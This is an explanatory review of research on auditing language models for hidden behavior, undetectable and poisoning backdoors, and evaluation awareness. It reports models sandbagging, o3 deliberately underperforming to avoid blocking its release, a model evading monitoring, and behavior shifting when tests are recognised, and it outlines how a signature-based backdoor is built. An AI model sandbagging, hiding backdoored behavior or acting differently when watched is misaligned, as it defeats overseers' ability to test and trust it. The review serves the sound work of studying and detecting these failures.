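In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. The behaviors included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers combined two ways of planting each behavior with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. An automated investigator, a small language model, then questioned each one and submitted ten guesses at its planted behavior. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

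The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to produce many varied prompts. Flattery and self-promotion were easy to find because they showed up in ordinary answers. Deferring to users was harder to find, and the investigator found it in only 17 of 64 attempts without special tools. Tools that examine a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but made almost no difference on models that had learned the behavior from example conversations.

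Ten guesses is generous, but the investigator was also cheap and had a small budget. Human experts with more time might do better. They might also do worse on a model with nothing hidden, since this investigator knew that every model it examined had something hidden.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless a password appeared. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which ones. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. The first team had given its models odd but harmless habits, such as double negatives, which looked suspicious. The second team then got another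 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, about as many as it would have by tossing a coin for each model.

Training on a single correct worked example restored full performance in every sandbagging model, although it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too. A developer may therefore be able to find out what a model can do without knowing whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-based sandbagging may be easier to remove than sandbagging a model arrives at by its own reasoning. They also had too few models, and only one team of auditors, to estimate a detection rate.

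### Backdoors that no test can find

Some hidden behavior may be impossible for any auditor to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has set aside, and the model does well. But the company has a secret key that lets it change tiny details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

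The company can do this with a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check.

1. The company adds a component to the trained model that checks whether the fine details of an application contain a valid signature for the rest of it.
2. Without a valid signature, which is practically always the case for honest customers, the model gives its ordinary answer.
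3. With a valid signature, the model gives whatever answer the company wants.

The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original. Cryptographers believe that no feasible amount of computing can forge one. The method works on any yes-or-no model like this, and neither random testing nor guided search would expose it. However, the proof covers only testers who send inputs and read the answers. Someone examining the model's weights might notice the extra component.

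Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has the weights and all the training data. The company follows the agreed training method and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. This stronger result covers only two types of model, both much simpler than a language model, and depends on certain well-studied mathematical problems being as hard as cryptographers think.

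The researchers considered three remedies. The bank could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company ran the training correctly, but that works only if the company contributes nothing except computing power. A little further training by the bank may not help, because the signature backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each application can destroy the trigger if the bank knows roughly how large the company's changes to the applications are.

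Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that attackers who can only slip mislabelled examples into someone else's training data cannot obtain this kind of protection. A defender with as many examples as it took to teach the model to recognise the trigger can run the same training and obtain a copy of the recogniser. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was very hard.

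The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make these hard to obtain. His result is therefore most useful after an incident has supplied such examples. It concerns reconstructing a trigger, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

Both proofs assume that a person plants the hidden behavior, so they aren't evidence that a model would develop such behavior in ordinary training. But the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues does rule out a general question-and-answer audit that could certify any model as free of hidden behavior.

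### Measuring evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. Researchers did not plant it. In 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus, while searching a long document, had remarked that one odd sentence might be there "to test if I was paying attention". Researchers now commonly measure evaluation awareness in three ways.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
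|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether a conversation came from a test | The model's ability to tell the difference | The question itself raises the subject |
| Read the reasoning the model writes before it answers | Whether the model mentions tests unasked | The model may recognise a test and write nothing about it |
| Examine the model's internal activity | Whether tests and real use look different inside the model | The difference may have no effect on behavior |

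In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used the questioning method on 12 models. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about each record. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers scored highest in its family.

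Some of this may come from the style of the records. Every model tended to rate conversations with Claude models as real, and 11.25% of the variation in scores for real conversations depended on which model had produced the conversation. Li and colleagues corrected for this and stress that they measured an ability. A model that can recognize a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested without being prompted.

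Researchers read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer, to see whether it considers that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published the best-known result in September 2025. They gave OpenAI's o3 model *alignment tests*, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intended. The share of samples in which o3 wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over a stretch of training that rewarded it for solving hard problems.

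In a post for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) traced the rise. It happened before any safety training, and the problems o3 was solving included no alignment tests. On tests of ability, o3 never wrote that it was in an alignment test, though it wrote more about grading and hidden checks. Longer reasoning didn't explain the rise, which also happened in a scenario where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

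The 20.6% figure is a poor guide to intent. o3 used words such as "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, and it could recognise a test yet guess wrongly which answer would earn the reward. It misbehaved in these scenarios about as often at the end of training as at the start, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell from its written reasoning why it misbehaved. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, they confirmed this kind of reasoning in only about 0.03% of the model's turns.

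A model may also recognise a test without writing about it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared written reasoning with internal activity in six open models. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used the average difference in the numbers the model computes internally as a detector. At each model's best layer, the detector separated real conversations from test questions with a score above 0.7 on the same scale from guesswork to perfection. Yet at least 93.9% of the models' answers contained no sign of awareness, and the detector hardly predicted which answers would contain one.

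This makes the published rates hard to compare. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. The trade site Forkast reports that Apollo later measured 43% for a trial version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate may have fallen because the newer model recognised fewer tests, because it wrote about fewer of those it recognised, or because the scenarios had changed.

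Other developers' *system cards*, the documents that describe tests of a new model, mostly report that models are becoming more aware of being tested. Anthropic found "significantly higher" awareness in Claude Sonnet 5's written reasoning than in that of earlier models, and its card for Claude Mythos 5 adds that such awareness is not always put into words. Two of Anthropic's measures disagreed for Claude Opus 4.8, and *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the company trusted the one showing a rise. Refusals can also affect how often a model mentions tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on an earlier card, Claude Mythos Preview mentioned tests about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, mainly because it refused more and phrased its refusals differently.

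Heidari and colleagues cite a system card in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) reproduces an example in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly identified a test and decided not to misbehave. The model did not seem to realise that anyone would read its reasoning. One example can't show how often this happens, so researchers have tried to suppress models' recognition of tests and see what changes.

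Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with tests while Claude Opus 4.6 worked, and its card lists trials of the altered model on deception, flattery and knowledge of biology, among other things. *Claude Opus 4.6*, another of Mowshowitz's commentaries, quotes the finding that some kinds of misbehavior increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, while most other results changed little. Anthropic concluded that the model might be somewhat easier to misuse in practice than its tests suggested. It also offered an innocent explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case the suspicion would protect real users too.

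Other experiments, several of them reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), have had mixed results. In some, adding or removing a model's thoughts about tests changed how often it acted covertly. In others, mostly on open models, this had little effect on the answers, and where the effect was larger, its direction varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models that compared how often each complied with requests when it believed it was being observed and when it did not. The difference exceeded one percentage point in only five models.

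GPT-5 took fewer covert actions overall when it had written that it was in an alignment test, but Apollo Research found that differences between the scenarios explained the link. The correlation does not by itself show that GPT-5 behaved well because it was being tested. If some scenarios are both easy to recognise as tests and unlikely to lead to covert actions, recognition and good behaviour will go together even if recognition has no effect on behaviour.

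A model's behavior also depends on what kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on safety prompts. When the model's reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. A single rate of evaluation awareness combines these cases, even though they push behavior in opposite directions. Li and colleagues raise the related possibility that a model might behave *worse* in a test because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences, in which case tests would overstate the danger.

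### What testers and developers still catch

Internal tests do find problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still shows some failures in the company's alignment tests. Those failures are evidence against the extreme version of the worry, in which a capable model hides its problems in every test. They don't show what share of the problems the tests caught, just as statistics on software flaws leave out those nobody has found.

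In an OpenAI test that simulated more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, citing evaluation awareness as one reason. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehavior, and that the model could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

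Developers can look inside their models, but few outsiders can unless the model is open. Developers can record internal activity, suppress parts of it, rerun the same situation thousands of times and train the model further. Using such methods on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found evidence that the model internally represented some reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out. A tester who relied on the model's answers might have taken those actions for honest mistakes. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need similar access because models' awareness of being tested increasingly affects tests that use only their outputs.

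But the results so far don't show that access makes up for what tests miss. In *AuditBench*, the tools that read internals did worse than the best tools that only asked questions. In the sandbagging game, a detector of internal signs of deception correctly flagged one sandbagger but also flagged models that weren't sandbagging. Reading weights is far harder than reading code, and even in OpenSSL, whose code anyone could read, a missing length check went unfixed for two years.

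### Should testers assume a hostile system?

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* argues for caution, mainly because developers increasingly use test results to build *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause grave harm. If the system might act strategically, the tests have to allow for that possibility.

The security record offers some support for assuming the worst, which is usually better than discovering years later that an assumption was false. Needham and Schroeder's protocol failed because its designers assumed that every member of the network was honest, and the flaw went undiscovered for 17 years. Log4Shell was possible because Log4j treated logged text as harmless. In both cases, the makers trusted part of the system without checking whether it deserved trust.

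The opposing view is that the security record concerns attackers who certainly exist and have stable goals, such as thieves who want money. The software and chips behind Heartbleed and Spectre had no intentions, so these flaws can't show how likely an AI system is to have any. To hide a tendency deliberately, a model would need an aim that stays the same across separate conversations, and it would have to make the same choice every time in thousands of tests. o3 doesn't appear to be that consistent, since its beliefs about its situation shift and are often mistaken. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found no sign that it had adopted a generally malicious character.

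The two sides disagree about testing less than they seem to, because a model doesn't need goals to behave differently in a test. The models in *Sleeper Agents* changed their behavior in response to a date. If training accidentally associates a certain style of prompt with grading, a model could behave better when prompted in that style, and a clean test result would be misleading even without any intent to deceive.

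What testers should do next depends on whether the model's goals explain why it behaves differently when tested. If it is responding to superficial cues, developers can remove them and make tests more realistic. If it has a lasting reason to pass, it may learn to recognise the realistic tests too. One way to tell which is happening is to change what the model stands to gain and keep the rest of the scenario the same.

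OpenAI gave o3 two versions of a quiz. In one, the instructions said that a score above a certain threshold would block the model's release, and in the other that a score below it would. During training, o3's reasoning about being in a test increased significantly only in the version that gave it a reason to do badly. The finished model underperformed on purpose in 10.8% of samples of that version, up from 1.7% before its safety training, apparently in part because of the consequences for its release. These results are hard to explain by superficial cues alone. But the instructions told o3 what was at stake, and a single quiz is weak evidence that a model would pursue the same aim when the instructions don't mention release.
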